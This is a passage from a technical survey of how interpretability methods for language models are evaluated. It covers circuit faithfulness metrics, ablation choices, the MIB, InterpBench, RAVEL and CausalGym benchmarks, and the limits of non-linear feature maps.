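- It is complete if F(C \ K) stays close to F(M \ K) for every set K of its components.
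- It is minimal if, for each component v, there is some set K such that removing v from C \ K changes the score substantially.

The last two criteria need K because of redundancy. A model may have two identical chains of heads, either of which can produce the answer alone. A circuit with only the first chain is faithful but incomplete, because when that chain is removed from both, the model can still answer through the second chain and the circuit can't. In a circuit with both chains, removing one head has no effect unless the researcher removes the other chain first.

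The IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. Each head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the full difference for some choice of K. The circuit was weaker on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole group such as the name movers, revealed no problem, but Wang and colleagues found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 by building up K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so a circuit may pass this test only because the search missed the subsets with large gaps.

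They also tried a simpler circuit, without the negative and backup name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the published circuit. Faithfulness alone would favour the simpler circuit, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete.

### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define how a researcher ablates a circuit.

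| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features |
| Type of part | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, a value from another prompt, noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

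Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. The expected result depends on which components the researcher intervenes on and whether the run is clean or corrupted. If the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit in a clean run, the model should still perform the task. If the researcher restores the circuit in a corrupted run, performance should return. Both experiments measure faithfulness, but in the second, the restored values can also reach the output through edges outside the circuit.

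Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit. Wang's team had obtained the 87 per cent figure by ablating nodes, using means over three-name prompts, and keeping each head only at the token positions where the circuit places it.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and with the specified token positions the median rose well above 100 per cent. This happened even though ablating edges is in principle the stricter test, since it also cuts connections between the circuit's own heads that the circuit does not include. Inserting values from single three-name prompts instead of means lowered the score, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ignoring the token positions also lowered it. With some combinations the score fell below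 zero because the circuit scored the wrong name above the correct one.

Smaller details also affected the score, which rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means and was higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause. Even with all the choices fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

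The result for a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays depended heavily on the replacement values. Pythia-2.8B had to choose between football, baseball and basketball. Ablating the whole model with mean values left it guessing, and it got about a third of the answers right. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right, because the inserted values pointed to the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0 per cent with these values. This does not refute the original work on the circuit, which was only meant to find where the model recalls the fact, but it shows that a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation method is stated.

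Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the signal that the next word should be a name, so an IOI circuit has to include the mechanism that produces this signal. Mean ablation leaves the signal in place, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. They still think the test should match how the circuit is specified, so a circuit defined by edges and positions should be tested by ablating edges at those positions. By that rule, the best test of the IOI circuit is the one on which it scores well above 100 per cent, so the circuit omits something that normally reduces the logit difference.

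### Statistical tests of six circuits

It is not obvious whether 87 per cent is a good score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such judgements with three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
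- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge does in at least 90 per cent of cases. To obtain irrelevant edges, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so the true circuits are known. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation, came from toy transformers. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits came from GPT-2 small.

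| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 logits above it on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest would pass. Passing means only that the test found no significant evidence of a defect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real defects.

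The two circuits in GPT-2 small, IOI and Greater-Than, were both more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. However, many of their edges were unnecessary, since removing about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's changed faithfulness little.

Another test measured the damage from removing a circuit. Ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit with counterfactual values did more damage than ablating the entire model. Vaidyanathan's team later found the same pattern when they compared ablating 26 heads with ablating all 144. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues therefore advise against judging a circuit only by how much damage its removal does.

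### A benchmark with fixed prompts

When each team chooses its own prompts and ablation, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardizes these choices. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and another tests methods for locating single variables.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the materials. The circuit track has four tasks:

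- the IOI task;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?";
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as one that states that a box is brown and then asks for its colour;
- the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions, split into an easy and a hard part.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model is at least 75 per cent accurate on it, since a circuit for a task the model can't do would be hard to interpret.

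Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, so all methods are tested on the same contrast. Researchers can train and tune their methods on public data, but the official evaluation uses a private test set. For the IOI task, the private set contains names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data, which penalises methods that learn particular names. IOI has 1,000 private prompts, but the multiple-choice task has only 50, so small differences on that task are unreliable.

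Researchers submit either an importance score for every component or nine circuits that range in size from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model. Size is the number of edges, and a node counts as all its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only a quarter of the dimensions of a component with 100 outgoing edges, those dimensions count as 25 edges.

### Two scores from one curve

The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

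f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The full model scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0.

Subtracting m(∅) changes what a middling score means. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −4 with everything ablated, because the counterfactual values make the model prefer the other answer. A circuit with no preference between the two answers then scores (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Wang's team divided by the full model's logit difference alone, so the same circuit would score 0 on their scale.

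A circuit scores above 1 if it leaves out components that lower the logit difference. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the logit difference, the negative name movers subtract 1.5, and the ablated baseline is 0. The full model's logit difference is then 3.5, so a circuit with only the name movers scores 5/3.5, or about 1.43.

MIB plots faithfulness against circuit size and computes two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

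For example, suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0, 1.2 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.5 and 1. Joining these values with straight lines gives

CPR = 0.5 × (0 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1)/2 = 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85.

The distances from 1 at the same sizes are 1, 0.2 and 0, so

CMD = 0.5 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35.

A second method with a faithfulness of 0, 1 and 1 would have a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. The first method scores better on CPR and the second on CMD. A method does well on CPR by finding the parts that help with the task and leaving out those that hinder it, whereas CMD measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, including the parts that lower the model's task score. CMD is therefore the better measure for explaining the model's behaviour.

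Both scores give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the model cover only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so a method whose circuits reproduced none of the behaviour up to 0.5 per cent and all of it from 1 per cent onwards would have a CMD below 0.01. Half of the axis lies between the largest submitted circuit, at 50 per cent, and the full model. This explains why random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7 instead of 1. If they reproduce none of the behaviour at any size up to 50 per cent, the straight line from there to the full model brings the CMD down to 0.75.

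### Models with a known circuit

Faithfulness scores cannot show whether a method has found the right circuit, because nobody knows the right circuit in an ordinary language model. Tracr models have known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers trained to follow a known circuit, with weights more like those of ordinary models. The circuits for 85 of them came from Tracr programs, and the other used a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

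The training works as follows:

1. The researchers assign each step of the known program to a head or MLP in a new network, which also has spare components.
2. They run the program and the network on two inputs, and copy the value of one step from the second run into the first, in both the program and the network.
3. They train the network to give the same output as the program after the swap.
4. They also swap the values of components with no assigned step, and penalise any change in the output.

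Earlier work had used only the first three steps. When Gupta and colleagues left out the fourth step, the spare components affected the output, so the intended circuit was not the whole mechanism.

The benchmark scores a circuit-finding method by comparing its ranking of the edges with the known circuit. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On 16 of the models, ACDC, which tests edges one by one, did best, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly. Subnetwork probing, an older method that learns by gradient descent which components to keep, was clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons with hand-built circuits had not found a clear difference between those two methods.

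Such a test can show that a method misses edges that matter or includes edges that don't, which no faithfulness score can establish. The method rankings may not carry over to ordinary models, however. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. They suggest that plain EAP did badly because of these small gradients. If so, its low score is partly a result of how they trained the models.

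They offer two kinds of evidence that the models are realistic. In the layer they examined, the weights had nearly the same distribution as in a normally trained network. And when they ablated everything that ACDC had rejected, the change in accuracy was closer to a normally trained network's than a Tracr model's was. But the normal networks in these comparisons were also tiny and performed a single task. The circuits in the benchmark models have clear boundaries because the fourth training step penalises components outside the circuit for affecting the output. Circuits may not have clear boundaries in a language model, where the same heads serve many tasks, and where backup heads and components that counteract others respond when a researcher removes a component.

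Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on their models will also fail on state-of-the-art ones. The small gradients in their models are a reason to doubt this, because a gradient-based method could fail on them and still do well on a model with normal gradients. Success on their models is also weak evidence that a method will work on large models, for the reasons above.

### How the methods ranked in 2025

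Mueller and colleagues tested existing methods when they released MIB, and the organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop then ran a competition on it. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, combined the scores of several methods. Their hybrid entry averaged scores from three variants of EAP and from edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. A second team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. It also controlled the share of edges with positive scores and chose the circuit by solving an optimisation problem. A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

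The table shows results for the three combinations of model and task that most entrants attempted. All of these results used counterfactual values. The two EAP-IG rows differ in whether the method blends the two prompts' token vectors or a component's activations.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Qwen multiple choice | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
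| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| Exact patching of each edge | – | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, token vectors | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Hybrid of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Edges with stable signs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
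| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid had the highest CPR in all three combinations. Differences in CMD were mostly tiny. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. They did not compare running times, although the hybrid requires running four methods.

Results were less consistent in larger models. On the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1, the entry that kept edges with stable signs did worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. On the hard part of ARC, also in Llama-3.1, plain EAP scored 0.18 and the two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.22 and 0.37, so the extra gradient steps that helped on the IOI task in Qwen made the results worse.

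The CPR and CMD scores in a table row cannot describe the same circuits. In GPT-2, EAP-IG with token vectors has a CPR of 1.85. This is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, so those circuits are on average at least 0.85 away from 1. But its CMD, which measures that average distance from 1, is 0.03. Presumably the evaluation kept the edges with the largest positive scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. The same list of importance scores can thus yield circuits that closely match the model's behaviour or circuits whose faithfulness is far above 1.

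Exact patching measures the true effect of each edge, which EAP and EAP-IG only estimate. Yet on both tasks in Qwen, its circuits had a lower CPR than those of EAP-IG with token vectors. This is probably because exact patching measures each edge while the rest of the model is intact, whereas the benchmark runs the chosen edges with everything else ablated. An edge that matters in the intact model may do little when the rest is ablated, so a more accurate importance score for single components, whatever the method, need not produce a better set.

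### Testing one intervention with another

Most of these methods estimate the effect of replacing one edge's value with a counterfactual one. The benchmark then scores them by replacing the values of all edges outside the circuit with counterfactual ones. The test is still informative, because the circuit has to work on new prompts and its edges have to work together. But the methods and the test both depend on the assumption that counterfactual values are the right replacement, so a good score isn't evidence for that assumption. This fits the comparison of replacement values by Mueller's team, in which counterfactual values did best by CMD but not at ranking the edges of a known circuit.

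Even for a known circuit, which edges belong to it can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues show this with a Tracr model that reads a string of letters and outputs the share of x's so far. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the calculation, so by this test the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, so by that test the edge is irrelevant.

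An earlier evaluation tested three methods that replace activations with values from other inputs, or approximate doing so, but it used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer. The methods left out an edge in that circuit, and the evaluation counted this as an error. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that matched the methods' own ablation, all three recovered it perfectly. The right answer for the InterpBench models also depends on the type of ablation, because their spare components have no effect under mean ablation but some do under zero ablation.

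Researchers can reduce the circularity by finding a circuit with one type of ablation and testing it with another, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the two ablations may define different tasks. Predicting how the intact model will behave on new inputs avoids the problem, because it requires no ablation. Wang and colleagues tried this with the IOI circuit. Since the circuit finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, they expected the model to make more errors if both names occurred twice. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands over an object. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent of the originals. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not in itself cause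 the errors.

The successful prediction supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, but it does not support the details of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in the new prompts, a behaviour their account of the circuit does not cover.

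## Benchmarks for concepts: changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

Suppose a researcher claims to have found the direction in which a language model represents a city's country. Patching that direction from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris makes the model place Paris in Japan. Copying the whole state would do the same, so this effect, however large, doesn't show that the direction represents only the country. The researcher also has to check that the city's other attributes stay as they were. If the patched model also completes "People in Paris speak" with "Japanese", the direction carries more than the country, and possibly everything the model has retrieved about the city.

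### Cause and isolation

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this check into a benchmark. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, each with at least four attributes. The attributes of its 3,552 cities are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test a feature for a city's continent, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", records the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo", and patches that value into prompts about Paris.

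| Prompt | Answer before the patch | Answer a good continent feature should give |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Asia |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French |

The sentence about Tokyo does not ask about continents, so the patch can't work by copying a ready-made answer. The benchmark scores the two requirements separately and averages them:

- cause = the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other entity's value;
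- isolation = the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes;
- score = (cause + isolation) / 2.

Suppose a continent feature changes the answer on 80 per cent of the continent prompts, and language and country are the only other attributes. If the language stays right on 90 per cent of its prompts and the country on 50 per cent, isolation is the average of those two, 70 per cent. The score is the average of 80 and 70, which is 75.

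A patch can score about 50 without separating one attribute from the others. Huang and colleagues mostly test on prompts that the model answers correctly, so a patch that did nothing would have a cause of 0, an isolation of 100 and a score of 50. A patch that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also score about 50, because its cause would be near 100 and its isolation near 0.

They compared eight methods on Llama2-7B, each at its best layer. One test used entities that the method had not seen in training, and the other used new prompts about familiar entities.

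| Method | What it learns from | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | Activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | Patching results | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | Patching results, both requirements | 53.7 | 53.9 |
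| DAS | Patching results | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | Patching results, both requirements | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. The multi-task methods add a term to the training loss for every other attribute, which rewards the model for keeping its original answer. Ordinary DAS has no such term, so patching its continent feature also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time.

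Methods whose training more closely resembles the test generally rank higher. The ranking is still informative because the test used new entities or prompts, but the comparison with SAEs is uneven. An SAE learns without any information about attributes, and Huang and colleagues then picked its latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute. This selects latents by their correlation with the attribute, which may explain part of their low score.

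Patching more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation, though multi-task DAS did well with only 4 per cent of the dimensions. For a city's country, its cause score was already fairly high at layer 8, but its isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The attributes therefore seem to become easier to separate as the model processes the city's name.

No method could separate country from language or latitude from longitude, although language could be separated from continent. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model. Huang and colleagues treat it as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

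A low isolation score may also reflect a limit of the isolation requirement. If a model works out a city's language from its country, then changing the country should change the language, and a perfectly accurate country feature would fail the test. The requirement makes sense for attributes that a model looks up separately, but not when it uses one to work out the other. A researcher can't tell which is the case from a low isolation score alone.

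### Sentence pairs and a control for what the method creates

RAVEL checks whether a feature changes too much. *CausalGym* addresses a different worry, that a method which learns from the model's outputs can produce an effect with little basis in the model. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built 29 grammar tasks, nearly all from an existing collection of psycholinguistic tests. Each task consists of paired sentences that differ in one grammatical feature:

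- "The author near the senators" should continue with "is".
- "The authors near the senators" should continue with "are".

Both sentences are grammatical, and the distracting noun "senators" is the same in both. A method has to find a single direction such that patching it from the second sentence into the first makes the model prefer "are". Let p be the model's probabilities on the first sentence before the patch, and p\* its probabilities after. The score is the log odds-ratio

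log [ (p(is) / p(are)) × (p\*(are) / p\*(is)) ].

If "is" starts at 0.6 and "are" at 0.1, the first ratio is 6. If the patch changes them to 0.2 and 0.4, the second ratio is 2. The score is then log 12, or about 2.5, and a patch with no effect scores log 1 = 0. The score equals the fall in the logit difference between "is" and "are", so it has the same advantages and drawbacks. For an overall score, Arora and colleagues take the best region of the sentence in each layer and average over the layers.

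The control task keeps the sentences but replaces the two answers with arbitrary words. For example, on a task about gendered pronouns, the method has to make the model switch between "dog" and "give" instead of "he" and "she". Nothing in English grammar links "dog" and "give" to gender, so any effect on the control task mostly reflects the method's ability to create one. The method's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

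| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had a much larger raw effect than the probe at every model size. In selectivity, DAS had no lead at 70 million parameters, and the probe did better in all the larger models. In Pythia-1B, the figures imply that DAS could shift the model's preference between the two arbitrary words by at least 7.4 on the same scale, more than twice the probe's effect on the real task. DAS also found effects in an untrained copy of this model.

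The control penalizes DAS more than the other methods. A probe learns only to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, and relabelling them "dog" and "give" doesn't change that task, so training can't steer the probe towards the new words. (Its selectivity can even exceed its effect, because patching along its direction sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect on the arbitrary words.) This comparison is the right one for measuring how much of an effect comes from access to the outputs, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction describes the model better. In the two tasks that Arora and colleagues examined in detail, DAS and the probe identified largely the same words in the sentence as important at each layer, and differed mainly in the size of their effects.

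All these figures are approximate because of the error that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in the released code. CausalGym also has no isolation test, so a direction that switched the verb from singular to plural and scrambled the rest of the sentence could still score highly.

### Testing the steps of a hypothesised program

In the second track of MIB, as with DAS, the researcher starts with a hypothesised program and has to find the features that hold one of its variables, not just an attribute. The score is interchange intervention accuracy.

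Mueller and colleagues chose the counterfactual prompts so that patching different variables should produce different answers. In the multiple-choice task, the program first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. For example, the clean prompt might label its options A to D, while the counterfactual prompt uses other letters and has its right answer, labelled Q, in second place. Patching the position should then make the model answer B, the second letter in the clean prompt, while patching the letter should make it answer Q. A feature that mixes the two variables will fail at least one of these tests.

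In the addition task, the variable is whether a 1 carries from the units to the tens. The model starts with 17 + 25, where the units add to 12 and a 1 carries. If a researcher patches in the carry variable from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

The track also includes the part of RAVEL that covers the country, continent and language of cities. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages averaged over layers.

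| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Position of answer | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 53 | 37 |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| Whole state | 53 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 35 |

"Neurons" here are the plain dimensions of the residual stream. They did better than SAE latents in every column, and DAS did better than both. The unevenness in the original RAVEL comparison can't fully explain this, because the latents were no longer selected by a classifier. Mueller and colleagues selected neurons, principal components and SAE latents in the same way, by training a mask to maximise the accuracy of the patches. The SAEs were the public GemmaScope and LlamaScope ones. SAEs trained specifically on these tasks might do better, but as ready-made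 units for finding a known variable, the public ones were worse than neurons.

DAS's win is less surprising, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, because it was the only method that could shape its features to fit the program. They treat it as a target for the unsupervised methods. Its absolute scores are also modest. Half of the RAVEL test prompts are about the patched attribute and half are about another, so a patch that did nothing would score about 50. DAS's 58 for the country is therefore a small gain, and SAE latents show no gain, with a score of 50.

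The average score over layers is more informative here than the score in the best layer. For the letter of the answer, copying the whole state scored 100 per cent in the best layer, presumably because the last token's state by then held the finished answer and little else that mattered. In other layers, copying the whole state also carried over the position, and the average over all layers was 77 per cent.

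No method convincingly found a representation of the carried 1 in the models' addition. Results for Gemma-2-2B were at chance, and those for Llama were only a little better. Part of this difference is probably due to tokenization, since Llama's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as one token and Gemma's splits it into digits. The failed search is poor evidence that the carry variable is absent, because the models may add numbers without carrying or may store the carry in a form that linear methods miss.

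Results on the IOI task are more positive. The four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carry both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues tried every way of assigning whole heads to these two variables, and the best assigned the position to three heads and the identity to the fourth. Selecting features within the heads predicted the model's logits somewhat better, so the separation between heads is incomplete.

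### Gains from non-linear methods

Only one team entered this track in the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition. Arad and colleagues describe its two submissions, both extensions of DAS. One adds a small neural network to the step that mixes the features. The other is simpler and only passes the features through tanh, a function that squashes large values.

On the RAVEL tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the simple version scored 84 per cent for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for DAS. The version with the extra network scored within a point of the simple one on all three. On the position of a multiple-choice answer, it raised Llama's score from 77 to 81. On the arithmetic carry, the simple version scored 53 and DAS 54, so if the carry has a non-linear form, this method did not find it.

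Arad and colleagues warn against concluding from the large gains for cities that the model represents these attributes non-linearly, because a sufficiently expressive method could find features that aren't in the model at all. Two details reduce this concern but don't rule it out. The extra network operated only during training, so the tested features may depend on a simpler map, and the simpler method did about as well as the more expressive one.

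### Why a flexible map can fit almost any hypothesis

The warning rests on a proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studies what happens when the map from a network's state to the program's variables can be any invertible function, rather than only a rotation, as in DAS. A researcher applies such a map, φ, to the state, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, and applies the inverse of φ to get a state that the network can continue from.

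Suppose a tiny network stores two inputs, each 0 or 1, as the state (x₁, x₂), and outputs "true" if both are 1. Someone conjectures that it runs a program that first checks whether the inputs are equal, then outputs "true" if they are equal and x₁ is 1. This program matches the network's output on every input, but the network never checks for equality.

Suppose a map φ keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with e, which is 1 if the inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The map is invertible, because x₁ and e together determine x₂. Start with the inputs (1, 0), for which e is 0, and swap in e = 1 from the inputs (0, 0). The program now predicts "true". The inverse map turns x₁ = 1 and e = 1 into the state (1, 1), and the network also outputs "true". The program and the network agree on every other swap too, so the conjecture scores 100 per cent, even though φ, not the network, performs the equality check.

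Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for any program and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that produces it.
4. The network has room for the program's steps, in the right order.
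5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means the map can identify which input produced a state, and so compute the value of any variable the program might have. The third means it can select a state that leads to whatever answer the program predicts. The proof covers swaps between values that arise from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers usually make.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail when a model's final layer is too narrow to make every word the top choice, though this seems rare in practice. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps because they usually can't do the lookup that the proof requires.

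The team also trained some maps, because a map that exists may still be impossible to learn. They used reversible neural networks as maps for Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task, with the order of the names as the hypothesised variable. These maps reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy on models of every size with random weights, even though those models could not do the task at all. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly along with the model's performance.

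These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But they show that a practical map can't fit everything. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, the accuracy for one hypothesis stayed near 50 per cent even with a non-linear map, apparently because the map was too small. The maps also failed when the names in the IOI test differed from those in training. A lookup table only works for entries that were in its training data, so testing a map on new names or cities is a strong check that it isn't one, though passing would not prove that the variable belongs to the model.

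Some information in neural networks seems to have a non-linear form, which a linear method will miss, so Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should use only linear maps. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled rule for doing so. The earlier debate about how powerful a probe should be didn't produce one either. Running the competition's methods on an untrained copy of Llama would show how much of their gain is possible without anything the model learned in training.

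### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If a feature is part of how a model solves a task, it should be useful for more than passing patching tests. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to use such features to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with another currency's. This should not change the answer, but it lowers the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent.

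Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. On familiar prompts, use DAS to find where the model holds a variable that the answer depends on.
2. Run the model on the new prompt, and record the variable's value and the model's answer.
3. Patch that value into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Measure how strongly the patched model gives the answer that the value should lead to.

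In the simplest case, this is the model's own answer to the new prompt. If the model reached that answer by its usual mechanism, patching the variable into other prompts should carry the answer over. If it reached the answer another way, the patch should fail more often, and the method predicts a mistake without needing examples of wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues compared it with two kinds of baseline: the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own words, and a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, usually from the state at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a correctly answered prompt above a wrongly answered one, so 0.5 is chance. For confidence, the table gives the best of four versions.

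| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IOI, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU exam questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

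Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of the earlier methods. It had no such lead on familiar inputs, where the probe scored 0.96 on the price task and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63. The probe had presumably learned something that correlated with right answers in dollars but had little to do with how the model compares prices.

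Part of the advantage could come from the procedure's many extra runs of the model rather than from the variable. Another comparison separates these explanations. When the team moved the same kind of probe from the last token to the variable's location, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.81 on IOI prompts with foreign names and from 0.63 to 0.69 on prices in another currency, but stayed at 0.69 on MMLU questions with distracting text. So knowing where the model holds the variable helps, at least on tasks with a well-understood mechanism. MMLU covers subjects from law to algebra, and the team's program for it described little more than the multiple-choice format.

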